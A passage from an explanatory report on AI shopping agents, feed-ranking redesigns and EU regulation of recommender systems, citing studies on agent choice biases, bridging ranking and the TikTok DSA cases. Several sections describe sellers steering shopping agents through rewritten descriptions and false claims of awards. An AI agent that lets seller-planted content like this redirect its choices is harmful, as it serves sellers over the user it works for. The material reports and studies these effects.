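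Priya's approval protects her well against fraud and obvious mistakes, such as ordering six lamps instead of one. It is a weak check on the agent's choice of lamp, because she can't tell whether it was a good one without knowing something about the other 47. OpenAI expects that people will eventually let agents choose and buy without asking for approval, within limits the users set on spending, categories or time.

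### What the companies offer, and who pays

In September 2026, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). On 2 December it opened them to subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that Plus subscribers pay nothing extra for Dots, which can now sign in to websites with a user's stored passwords. Only US subscribers can use Wallet.

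Dots also look for tasks their users haven't requested. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Here the agent also decides that there is something to act on, a choice that comes before any of Priya's five steps.

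Subscribers pay for Dots, and for now OpenAI takes no cut of their purchases. Under Instant Checkout, a 2025 feature for buying from certain merchants inside ChatGPT, it charged merchants a small fee on each sale. The fee did not affect prices or product results, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's 'Instant Checkout' Lets Users Shop Via ChatGPT*. Without a fee, OpenAI gains nothing directly from the sale of one product rather than another. It still has a reason to make the agent choose well, or at least choose things that people approve, because it benefits when subscribers stay.

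Dots compete with Meta's Muse, another personal agent, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it matters a lot whether advertisers can ever pay to influence what Muse suggests.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) cites the launch announcement for Amazon's own agent, Alexa for Shopping. Constantin notes that Amazon also stops outside agents from buying on its site. Amazon earns money there from sales of its own goods, commissions from other sellers, and advertising. Anyone who wants an agent to buy on Amazon must therefore use one whose owner has a stake in what it picks.

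Google, another company that earns most of its money from advertising, had an agent called Project Mariner by 2025. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) lists it among systems that can order groceries, fill in forms and book flights. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a payment protocol that Google developed with more than 60 organisations. The protocol uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for purchases by agents.

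### How agents choose in a simulated shop

Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop to find out what makes an agent pick one product over another. It displayed eight products in two rows of four, using listings from Amazon for goods such as staplers and toothpaste. The agent's instructions were to buy a good product for a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers generated 500 pages with random positions, labels, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then fitted a standard model of choice:

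P(agent picks product j) = e^(Uⱼ) ÷ (e^(U₁) + e^(U₂) + … + e^(U₈))

U is the total points a product gets for its position, labels, price and so on. Adding c points to U multiplies the odds of a pick by e^c. For GPT-4.1, the shop's "Overall Pick" label was worth 0.802 points, so it multiplies the odds by 2.23. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, and the label raises them to 2.23 to 9, a chance of 19.9%. The table shows the effects on a product that starts at 10%.

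| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The "Sponsored" label made all three models less likely to choose a product, but an advertiser usually buys a better position along with the label. By the study's estimates, a bottom-row product with a 10% chance of being chosen would have about a 25% chance with Claude Sonnet 4 if it moved to the top row with the label and the other listings stayed the same. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, its chance would barely reach 11%.

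For two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top raised its chance of being picked about as much as halving its price did. GPT-4.1 picked far more often from the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 picked more often from the middle two, where a product could get five times as many picks as in the bottom right corner.

The agents also failed some easy tests. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 did not choose it about 9% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 did not choose it 28.7% of the time.

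Telling agents to ignore position did little to reduce their position bias, and neither did giving them a plain text list instead of a web page. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label. Model updates could reverse a bias. The preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row, but the official release favored the top, so sellers could suddenly lose customers without changing anything.

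Sellers can adapt too, by rewriting their product descriptions, which is cheap to try repeatedly. The researchers had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features. The rewrite made no detectable difference in three quarters of cases, but in the others it produced large gains, up to 23.6 percentage points of market share for one phone cover.

The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that agents shop worse than people, who also favour the top of a page. The vague instructions probably made the biases larger, since a request for the cheapest stapler leaves the agent less to decide.

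*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) suggests that some position effects cost buyers little. Agents choosing between two options took the first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the products and prices were identical, every model nearly always took the first, which harms nobody. The useful measure is how much more an agent will pay for the first option. For models that responded to price, first place was worth at most 3.2% of the price. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for two models that largely ignored price. A buyer's loss therefore depends heavily on which model does the shopping. The models and layouts differ from those of 2025, so the smaller figures don't prove that agents have improved.

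### When sellers have agents too

A shop page sits still while an agent reads it. Bansal and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, simulated a market in which the sellers also had agents, which answered questions and made offers. Each customer wanted certain dishes from a restaurant, or certain jobs from a contractor, along with extras such as parking. The researchers scored each purchase by

utility = value × fit − price

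A purchase's score is fit × value − price. Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. For example, if a customer wants a meal that costs $10 on average, the right meal for $9 scores 20 − 9 = 11, while a $7 meal at a restaurant without the required parking scores 0 − 7 = −7.

When the agents were given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred lowered customers' total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they could see.

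The order of search results hardly affected what the leading models here chose, but the order of offers had a very large effect. Agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third, so a restaurant in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from cooking better. Taking the first acceptable offer is sensible if the offers are equally good, but Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit helps to explain why more search results led to worse purchases.

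Some of the sellers' descriptions falsely claimed awards or large numbers of happy customers. These claims had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but brought the sellers extra payments from weaker models. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that sellers' own content could also steer a personal agent towards their products when it advises a user before buying. The study used only simulated users.

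### An agent between the user and the platform

People can also use an agent to resist a platform's ranking. In *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026), the agent runs on the user's side and has no access to the platform's data or code. The user states a wish in ordinary words, such as an even mix of old and new films. The agent starts with the ten items the platform recommends beside an item such as a film. It picks the most promising one, opens its page in the background, and adds the recommendations there to its list of candidates. After eight rounds, it selects ten items to show the user.

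In the hardest test, the agent had to find five films from before 1990 and five from later, using only their titles. It succeeded for 68% of 100 users, while the platform's list succeeded for none. For household goods, the target was five items below the median price of $19.99 and five at or above it. The agent's success rate was 64%, and the platform's was 16%. An older method that reordered the platform's ten items did no better than the platform, because reordering a list doesn't change which items are in it.

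Sato used public datasets and a stand-in for the platform, and measured whether the lists met the request, not whether anyone enjoyed them. The method also works only if the platform lets an agent open its pages. A company can refuse, as Amazon does with outside agents that try to buy things.

### An agent that tunes the feed

Platforms have agents of their own. In *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a team at Meta describes a language model that adjusts a live recommender every three days. It doesn't choose videos for anyone. It changes settings that engineers used to set by hand and seldom revisited, such as how many candidate videos each of several sources may supply. The aim in each cycle is to

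maximise J(s) subject to c(s) ≤ B

Here s stands for the settings, J for engagement, c for the running cost and B for a fixed budget. The language model reads statistics on each source, along with its last three sets of changes and their measured effects, and proposes new settings. A conventional program then makes sure they fit the budget. The model improves because it reads its earlier results, and it is never retrained.

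On a video service, the agent's first proposal slightly raised watch time. The second made too large a change and had no detectable effect. After several more cycles, an A/B test on millions of users showed 0.16% more viewing sessions and 0.15% more watch time at no extra cost. Separate settings for new users with little history raised their sessions by 0.23%. On another service, the agent saved millions of dollars a year in computing costs without lowering engagement.

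These gains are small, and may come from showing people videos they like better. But the method meets the stricter test for influence optimisation because it selects changes by their effect on behaviour. Engineers have long done the same with A/B tests, with a few people working over several weeks. With this method, each deployment costs tens of dollars in language-model use. A person still supervises, though Azhar and colleagues expect automatic safeguards to replace much of this work.

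The agent may also misjudge its own effects. Without an A/B test, it compares the days before and after a change, so it could mistake the effect of a public holiday for its own. It also has no data on whether people were glad they watched.

### Protection, or influence out of sight

One argument for delegating choices to an agent is that it lacks some of the human weaknesses that interfaces exploit. An agent doesn't get tired, and it can read the fifth page of results as easily as the first. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, labels such as "Only 3 Remaining" either had no clear effect on the agents' choices or made them less likely to choose the product. "Sponsored" labels also reduced how often agents chose a product, whereas in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, labels and a warning barely changed what people chose. People can also instruct an agent when they are calm, and so act on preferences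 they endorse without seeing tempting products along the way.

Critics of delegation can accept all this and reply that companies now influence the agent instead of the shopper. A seller who can't hurry Priya with a countdown can rewrite a description to suit her agent, answer its enquiry first, or seek the platform's endorsement. The company that runs the agent can favour sellers who pay. Priya could scroll past an advertisement on a results page, but she can't do that when her agent has already discarded 47 lamps. She may come to approve its choice as routinely as a bank refuses an applicant with a low credit score.

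The evidence so far supports each side on different points. Agents seem to resist some tricks aimed at people, but they also have weaknesses that people may lack. None of these experiments measured whether real customers were better off, and the simulated shops mostly left out the agent's owner, whose interests are central to the critics' case.

Approval rates won't settle it. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, argue that an agent's offer of help needs comparing with silence:

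gain from acting = value of the best permitted action − value of doing nothing

This is another treatment effect, measured by what the user gains. They also insist that permission come from a verified act of consent. An agent shouldn't infer it because someone accepted similar help last week.

A good trial would randomly assign people who want to buy similar things either to shop for themselves or to delegate to an agent. It would compare the prices they paid, how often they returned purchases and, some months later, whether they would make the same choices after seeing the alternatives their agent rejected. If those who delegated paid less and would still make the same choices, the case for protection would be much stronger.

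To test the effect of commercial terms separately, the company would have to run the same requests through two copies of its agent, one that earns a fee from certain sellers and one that doesn't, and compare what they buy. Outsiders can approximate this by sending identical requests before and after a company introduces fees, but prices and models change in the meantime. They would learn more from a record of every product the agent considered and rejected, with its reasons, which the approval screen doesn't show.

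## Ranking for other goals: what the redesigns achieved

A fuller record of what an agent rejected would help outsiders judge its choices, but it would not change the agent's objective. Researchers who work on feeds have tried changing the objective. Their systems still score every post and sort by score, but they replace predicted engagement with approval from opposed groups, the answers people would give in a survey, or values each user selects. Some also let users choose an outside service to do all the ranking.

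### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people who usually disagree both approve of. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, describe the aim as more understanding and trust across divides, which doesn't require anyone to change sides. A simple way to compute a score is to measure a post's approval in each group and keep the lowest figure:

bridging score = min(approval on the left, approval on the right)

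This rule, max-min agreement, is one of two that *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied to statements discussed by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Here it is with four invented posts:

| Post | Chance of a like or reply | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about the right's leader | 30% | 70% | 5% | 5 |
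| Joke about the left's leader | 26% | 8% | 60% | 8 |
| Otters holding hands | 18% | 62% | 60% | 60 |
| Both parties save a rural clinic | 9% | 45% | 40% | 40 |

Engagement ranking gives the order in the table. Bridging puts the otters first, then the clinic, then the two jokes. On a site where four in five users are on the left, the joke about the right's leader has 57% approval overall and the clinic only 44%, so ranking by average approval would put that joke above the clinic, while the bridging scores would stay the same.

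Ovadya and Thorburn worry that rewarding approval from both sides will fill feeds with cat videos. To avoid this, a platform would probably have to restrict the score to political posts or combine it with other scores. Meta added "diverse engagement" to its ranking of comments in 2021. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), the company's internal experiments had found less polarizing content and fewer views of bullying comments. X has been more cautious with posts. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) describes a trial in which selected users rated posts that had early likes, to help develop an algorithm for finding posts liked by people with different perspectives. Social Media Today reported that X said at the time the ratings would not affect a post's reach.

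### Community Notes

X uses bridging in earnest in Community Notes, where volunteers write notes correcting or adding context to misleading posts, and rate one another's notes. At first a note appeared if a large enough share of raters, 84%, found it helpful. In February 2022 the company switched to a model that predicts each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how lenient the rater is, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that the model infers from past ratings. The product of the two positions accounts for raters liking notes from their own side. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness, and X publishes the note if iₙ is at least 0.40.

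Suppose 95% of raters at +1 on the scale call a note helpful, but only 5% of those at −1 do. If nine raters in ten are at +1, the note gets 86% approval and passes the old rule. The new model puts its appeal to a rater in the middle at 0.5. If μ and iᵤ together come to 0.3, iₙ is 0.2 and the note stays hidden. A second note that 80% of both sides find helpful would fail the old rule, but its iₙ is 0.5, so it appears. (The real calculation includes some further corrections.)

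*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch. A measure of how cleanly contributors divided into two camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Contributors also became more negative, and the share of hostile interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Both changes appeared among contributors who were active in both periods, so newcomers can't fully explain them. However, the service was growing and the study had no control group. Ten outside evaluators judged 160 of the notes and scored the later ones higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

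Requiring agreement also leaves most disputes without a published note. Bertani and colleagues cite findings that only about 13% of posts that have had a note written display one. They also cite findings that notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. The claims that most need a note may be among those left without one. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, reports the criticism that bridging can neglect contentious claims that are plainly true or false.

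### Surveys, sliders and other people's feeds

Survey-based ranking starts by asking some users about some posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. Nobody would answer that about everything they see, so engineers train a model on the answers to predict the chance of a "yes" for other posts, and use that chance as the score. The results depend on whether people who answer surveys are reasonably like those who don't, and on what the survey asks. When the Twitter researchers re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform that wanted to reduce that hostility would have to ask about it. Ovadya and Thorburn mention a proposal to ask users now and then how warmly they feel towards each party, and to link the answers to what they had just been shown.

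Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people choose the values directly. They took 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the user sets a slider for each value between −1 and 1:

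score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

If a user weights caring at 1 and achievement at −0.5, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for achievement scores 3. A boast rated 5 for achievement and 0 for caring scores −2.5.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise the re-ranked feeds. In the first experiment, 141 X users saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value they held strongly. They correctly picked the value-ranked feed 76% of the time. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, but they recognised their feed 73% of the time if they had moved one slider and about 62% if they had moved more.

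So people can see the sliders' effect, though it is fairly subtle when several values are in play. The order of the resulting feeds had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06, where 1 means identical). A random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero, so Jahanbakhsh and colleagues go too far when they conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. Each experiment lasted a single session and measured recognition, so neither can show whether people would be happier with such a feed after a month, or would still be using it.

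Users can also get a ranking from someone other than the platform. The social network Bluesky lets people subscribe to feeds built by outsiders, and services such as Skyfeed and Graze help them build their own. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a Bluesky feed that recommends academic papers. On platforms that don't allow outside feeds, a browser extension can reorder the feed after the platform sends it, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

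### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues invited other researchers to submit ranking algorithms meant to improve relations between people. Judges chose three, and the organisers added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the five algorithms to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American volunteers. Of the 9,386 people in the final sample, about 2,700 kept the platforms' own ranking as a control group.

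Uprank Bridging reordered posts and comments by the average of six qualities that Google classifiers detect in the text, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A second version also subtracted points:

score = constructive − ½ divisive − ½ toxic

"Divisive" covers content such as fearmongering and moral outrage, and "toxic" covers insults and threats. Both versions moved posts by about 15 places in a list of 50. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value. The model predicted a score from 1 to 5 for an average Democrat and an average Republican, and only the lower score counted, as in the otter example. Challenging Stereotypes swapped in posts that cut across party lines, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets, matched to the user's interests.

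The table shows each algorithm's effect compared with the control group. The first two columns are in standard deviations, and the last is in minutes a day across all three sites.

| Algorithm | Affective polarization | Reported experience | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 | −0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.30 |
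| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | +0.06 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.03 |
| All five together | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.19 |

The combined fall in polarization is statistically significant, as are the falls for Add News and for the version that demoted toxic posts. The algorithms' effects are too similar to say which works best. Stray and colleagues put the combined effect at 1.5 points on the 100-point scale of warmth, or about two and a half years of the recent rise in American polarization. That figure is less certain than the result for the full polarization index, because the change in warmth alone misses the usual threshold for significance. They also compare it with the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found on X, but that was a change in warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 points are a narrowing of the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties,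 partly because people cooled towards their own side.

The trial found no detectable effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence and beliefs about the other side's support for it. Even the people who got extra news did no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Trust in other people rose slightly.

With ten main outcomes, one result of this size could be luck. All five algorithms shifted polarization in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence against luck than five separate experiments would be, because the algorithms share one control group. Piccardi and colleagues' finding is probably stronger evidence. The effect also seems to depend on X, since it was about half as large, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, among people who hadn't used X on their computers before the trial.

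### Who stayed, and what they saw

The researchers screened more than 250,000 people to find these volunteers. Of those, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 completed a survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, in January 2025. People in the treatment and control groups dropped out at similar rates, so attrition probably didn't cause the effect. But it makes the result harder to apply to everyone else, since those who stayed were unusually patient, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

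The last survey also came before the six months were up, when two of the algorithms had been running for about four months and the other three for about three. Those three had started later on Facebook. The extension worked only in Chrome on a computer. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing that way, but their phone feeds were unchanged. A platform that changed the mobile feed as well would presumably have a larger effect. Stray and colleagues expect a further gain if writers and politicians adapted to the new ranking, which is plausible but untested.

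### Did engagement survive?

According to the paper's subtitle, a redesign can reduce polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". Daily time spent rose by 0.32 minutes on X but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit. Stafford points out in the newsletter post *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, as it had in earlier attempts to change a feed. Total time fell by about 2%, which could be chance, but a real loss of that size would be serious for a company that celebrates a gain of 0.15%.

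Nobody knows why X was different. Stafford speculates that X's ranking had become so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief. That fits four of the algorithms but not Diverse Approval, which cut time on X by half a minute a day. Alternatively, X's own recommender, which kept learning from what participants clicked, may have detected new interests and recommended posts to match, as seems to have happened with the sleep reminders in China.

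Users also reported slightly worse experiences, as measured by an index that covers meaningful connections, useful learning, upsetting posts and content that seemed bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes algorithms account for most of the decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other party may just be depressing, and says the team never properly tested the algorithms on users first. The version that demoted toxic posts looks like the best compromise, since it reduced polarization with no detectable harm to users' experience.

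### Turning down the loudest accounts

William Brady and colleagues got a better result on Bluesky, where they could build the whole feed themselves. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly.

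Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People using it thought their network was more hostile to the other party, and were less accurate in judging what others considered acceptable. Their posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. The third feed showed less toxic material than the engagement feed and gave people a more accurate idea of what others found acceptable. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

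This is good evidence that a feed can mislead people about each other even when it doesn't change how they behave. The comparison on enjoyment is less impressive. The researchers' engagement feed imitated the commercial ones, but Facebook has spent years tuning its own on millions of users, so the imitation is easier to beat. Bluesky's users also lean left.

### How many people would choose a different feed?

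In all these field trials, the researchers chose the ranking. There is little public evidence on how many people would choose one for themselves, but it suggests that the number depends on how much effort choosing takes. About a quarter of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were already using X's chronological feed, and most people in the screen-time experiment set limits that restricted them. The Challenge offered up to $10 and a chance to win $500, yet fewer than one in five of those who said they were interested and passed the rest of the screening installed the extension. Sharing browsing data with researchers is a lot to ask, so more people would surely use a built-in button.

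More choice can also put people off. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' study, some participants who could move all 19 sliders complained of having too many options, though some of those limited to two or five wanted more. Several members of the Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, which would offer ready-made prosocial feeds to Bluesky users, who would only have to pick one.

### Steering people towards each other

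One objection to prosocial ranking is that it steers people too. A company that tried five rankings and kept the one that most reduced dislike of the other party would be selecting for influence, just as if it had kept the one that most increased watch time. Ovadya and Thorburn reply that every feed allocates attention somehow, and that nobody examined engagement ranking this carefully before launching it. That is fair, but deliberate steering can still do harm, and they concede that a company able to reduce conflict could use the same methods to increase it.

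Consent would answer much of the objection. The Challenge's volunteers agreed to "small changes" in what they saw, but the recruitment message didn't mention their feelings about the other party, and mentioning them might have spoiled the experiment. Disclosure is easier for a platform than getting consent. X put a banner in the rating screen to tell Community Notes contributors that a majority no longer decided the outcome. But people who learn how a feed steers them still need an alternative to it, which is the argument for letting them choose.

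People who choose a calmer feed consent to its effects, but those who most despise the other party are probably the least likely to choose it. Making that feed the default would reach everyone, mostly without their consent. Sliders could also let people shut out every value they dislike, so Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how much anyone can filter out.

The remaining reply is that the criterion is impartial. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says that the Bluesky algorithm makes no "top-down decision about content" and only gives extreme users less influence. Bridging likewise treats left and right alike. Such a rule protects against a company that wants to help one party, and it is easier to check than good intentions. But it is not neutral, because someone has to decide which groups count. A prejudice against a minority would score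 highly on bridging if left and right shared it. Some campaigns for justice begin by angering most people, and a bridging feed would have ranked their early posts low.

Whether a redesign counts as a success can depend on what a company measures. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence. A company that surveyed its users only about animosity would have launched the intervention.

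## Laws and court cases on recommendation and manipulation

A company that changes its ranking decides for itself which effects on users to measure. For a long time the law did not regulate that decision and only required companies to disclose certain information. In 2002 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, told search engine companies to make clear which results somebody had paid for. In 2019 the EU adopted rules requiring marketplaces and search engines to disclose the main factors behind their rankings to the businesses they list and to shoppers.

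Disclosure depends on readers acting on the information, and it may not achieve much. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study, a warning and "Sponsored" labels barely reduced sales of the sponsored books. Newer laws go beyond disclosure. Some regulate interface features such as autoplay and default settings, a few restrict the objective a feed may pursue, and others hold companies responsible for outcomes such as harm to users' mental health.

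### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest services since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Five of its articles deal directly with ranking and manipulation.

| Article | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | No interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs free and informed decisions |
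| 27 | Online platforms | Terms that state the main parameters of any recommender and how users can change them |
| 34 | The largest platforms and search engines | A yearly assessment of systemic risks, including those from recommender design |
| 35 | The largest platforms and search engines | Reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 38 | The largest platforms and search engines | At least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling |

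"Largest" means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 27 is a disclosure rule. X could satisfy it by explaining that its feed predicts likes, replies and reports, and saying which of these matter most and why. The article doesn't require X to publish the weight it gives each prediction or to choose better weights.

Article 25 of the DSA is weaker than it sounds. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that it leaves out practices that EU consumer law or the GDPR already covers. It is also unclear whether the order of posts counts as part of an "interface". The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest services, fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the act. The Article 25 part of the decision concerned X's blue checkmark, not its ranking formula. Users could mistake the checkmark for proof of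 identity, although anyone could buy one.

Article 38 led Meta and TikTok to add feeds in 2023 that don't use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. But a company can offer such a feed and still make it tiring to keep using. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed, and in October 2025 the court ordered Meta to remember their choice.

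Article 38 requires platforms to offer an alternative to profiling, but it doesn't require that alternative to be good. In the 2020 election study, the chronological feed showed Facebook users more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic feed did. The article also doesn't help people who stay with the default.

Articles 34 and 35 are the most open-ended. The company writes the risk assessment, an outside auditor checks it, and the Commission can decide that it isn't good enough. These articles have led to at least one feature being withdrawn. In 2024, without first assessing the risks, TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that gave people points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings, and TikTok withdrew the rewards and made a binding commitment not to bring them back to the EU. The rewards were new and easy to separate from the rest of the app. The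 ordinary feed is a harder case, which the Commission took up in 2026.

### What a preliminary finding is

In 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings on the design of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. A preliminary finding is closer to a charge than to a verdict. It carries no penalty itself (PPC Land, 2026). The company may examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission still holds the same view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

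The company can also end a case by offering changes that the Commission then makes binding. TikTok did this in December 2025 over the transparency of its advertising, according to the law firm Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*. The Commission opened the same investigation in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary view on TikTok's addictive design.

### Scrolling, autoplay and "autopilot mode"

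On 6 February 2026, the European Commission published its preliminary view in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). It objected to the combination of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission said these features put people into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new videos, and that TikTok's risk assessment ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also found that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls demanded time and skill from parents. In a statement to Gizmodo, TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge them by every available means.

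On 10 July the Commission reached much the same conclusion about Meta. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how its optimisation of formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. In the Commission's preliminary view, the company's time limits, including those it switches on by default for teenagers, did not meaningfully reduce use.

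The remedies go beyond disclosure. The Commission wants Meta to change its interface by switching off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and introducing screen-time breaks that work. It also wants Meta to change its recommender's objective so that the system is "less engagement-oriented".

The articles require effective measures against serious risks to physical and mental well-being, but they don't mention autoplay or specify what a feed should maximise. The Commission therefore has to argue from the general requirement to particular settings. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and argues that the decision makes more sense as a strategic and symbolic act. A company could accept that the risk exists and still argue that it is entitled to choose the remedy. That argument is weak if the measures it has chosen don't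 reduce the risk, because the law requires effective ones.

### The rabbit hole case

The European Commission's preliminary finding of 6 November 2026 concerned TikTok's ranking itself. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that responds to each interaction with more of the same, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials told reporters no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before.

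Investigators deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, and the case isn't about removing them. One such video is probably harmless, but the Commission argues that hundreds in a row are harmful. Its team analysed about 20,000 videos and TikTok's internal documents with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. It concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while.

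TikTok already has a system, called dispersion, that is meant to prevent these runs of similar videos. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok's 2025 risk report doesn't specify how much repetition dispersion allows. In the report, TikTok rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. To support the second rating, it cites the number of videos removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether it works. For the tools that users operate themselves, TikTok reports how many people use them but not what happens to their feeds.

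Isola asks for an estimate of how much the safeguard reduces the repetition people see. TikTok seems to have been able to produce one. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that the company had withheld such protections from a control group of about 10% of its users. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death alone can't show what the missing protection would have done, but comparing the control group with users who had the protections could reveal a good deal about their effect, and would be much better evidence than a count of removals.

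TikTok has rejected the November finding as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). Outsiders can't fully judge the dispute, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. An engagement feed almost certainly gives people more of what they linger on. It is harder to show that the repetition makes them worse off, since someone who is already unhappy may look for sad videos and stay unhappy regardless of what the feed shows.

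The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of how long they watch. The Twitter study gives some support for this, because ranking by stated wishes made timelines less angry. The change may do less for the people the case is about, since a teenager with an eating disorder might sincerely ask for more videos about dieting.

### Would a feed break the AI Act's ban on manipulation?

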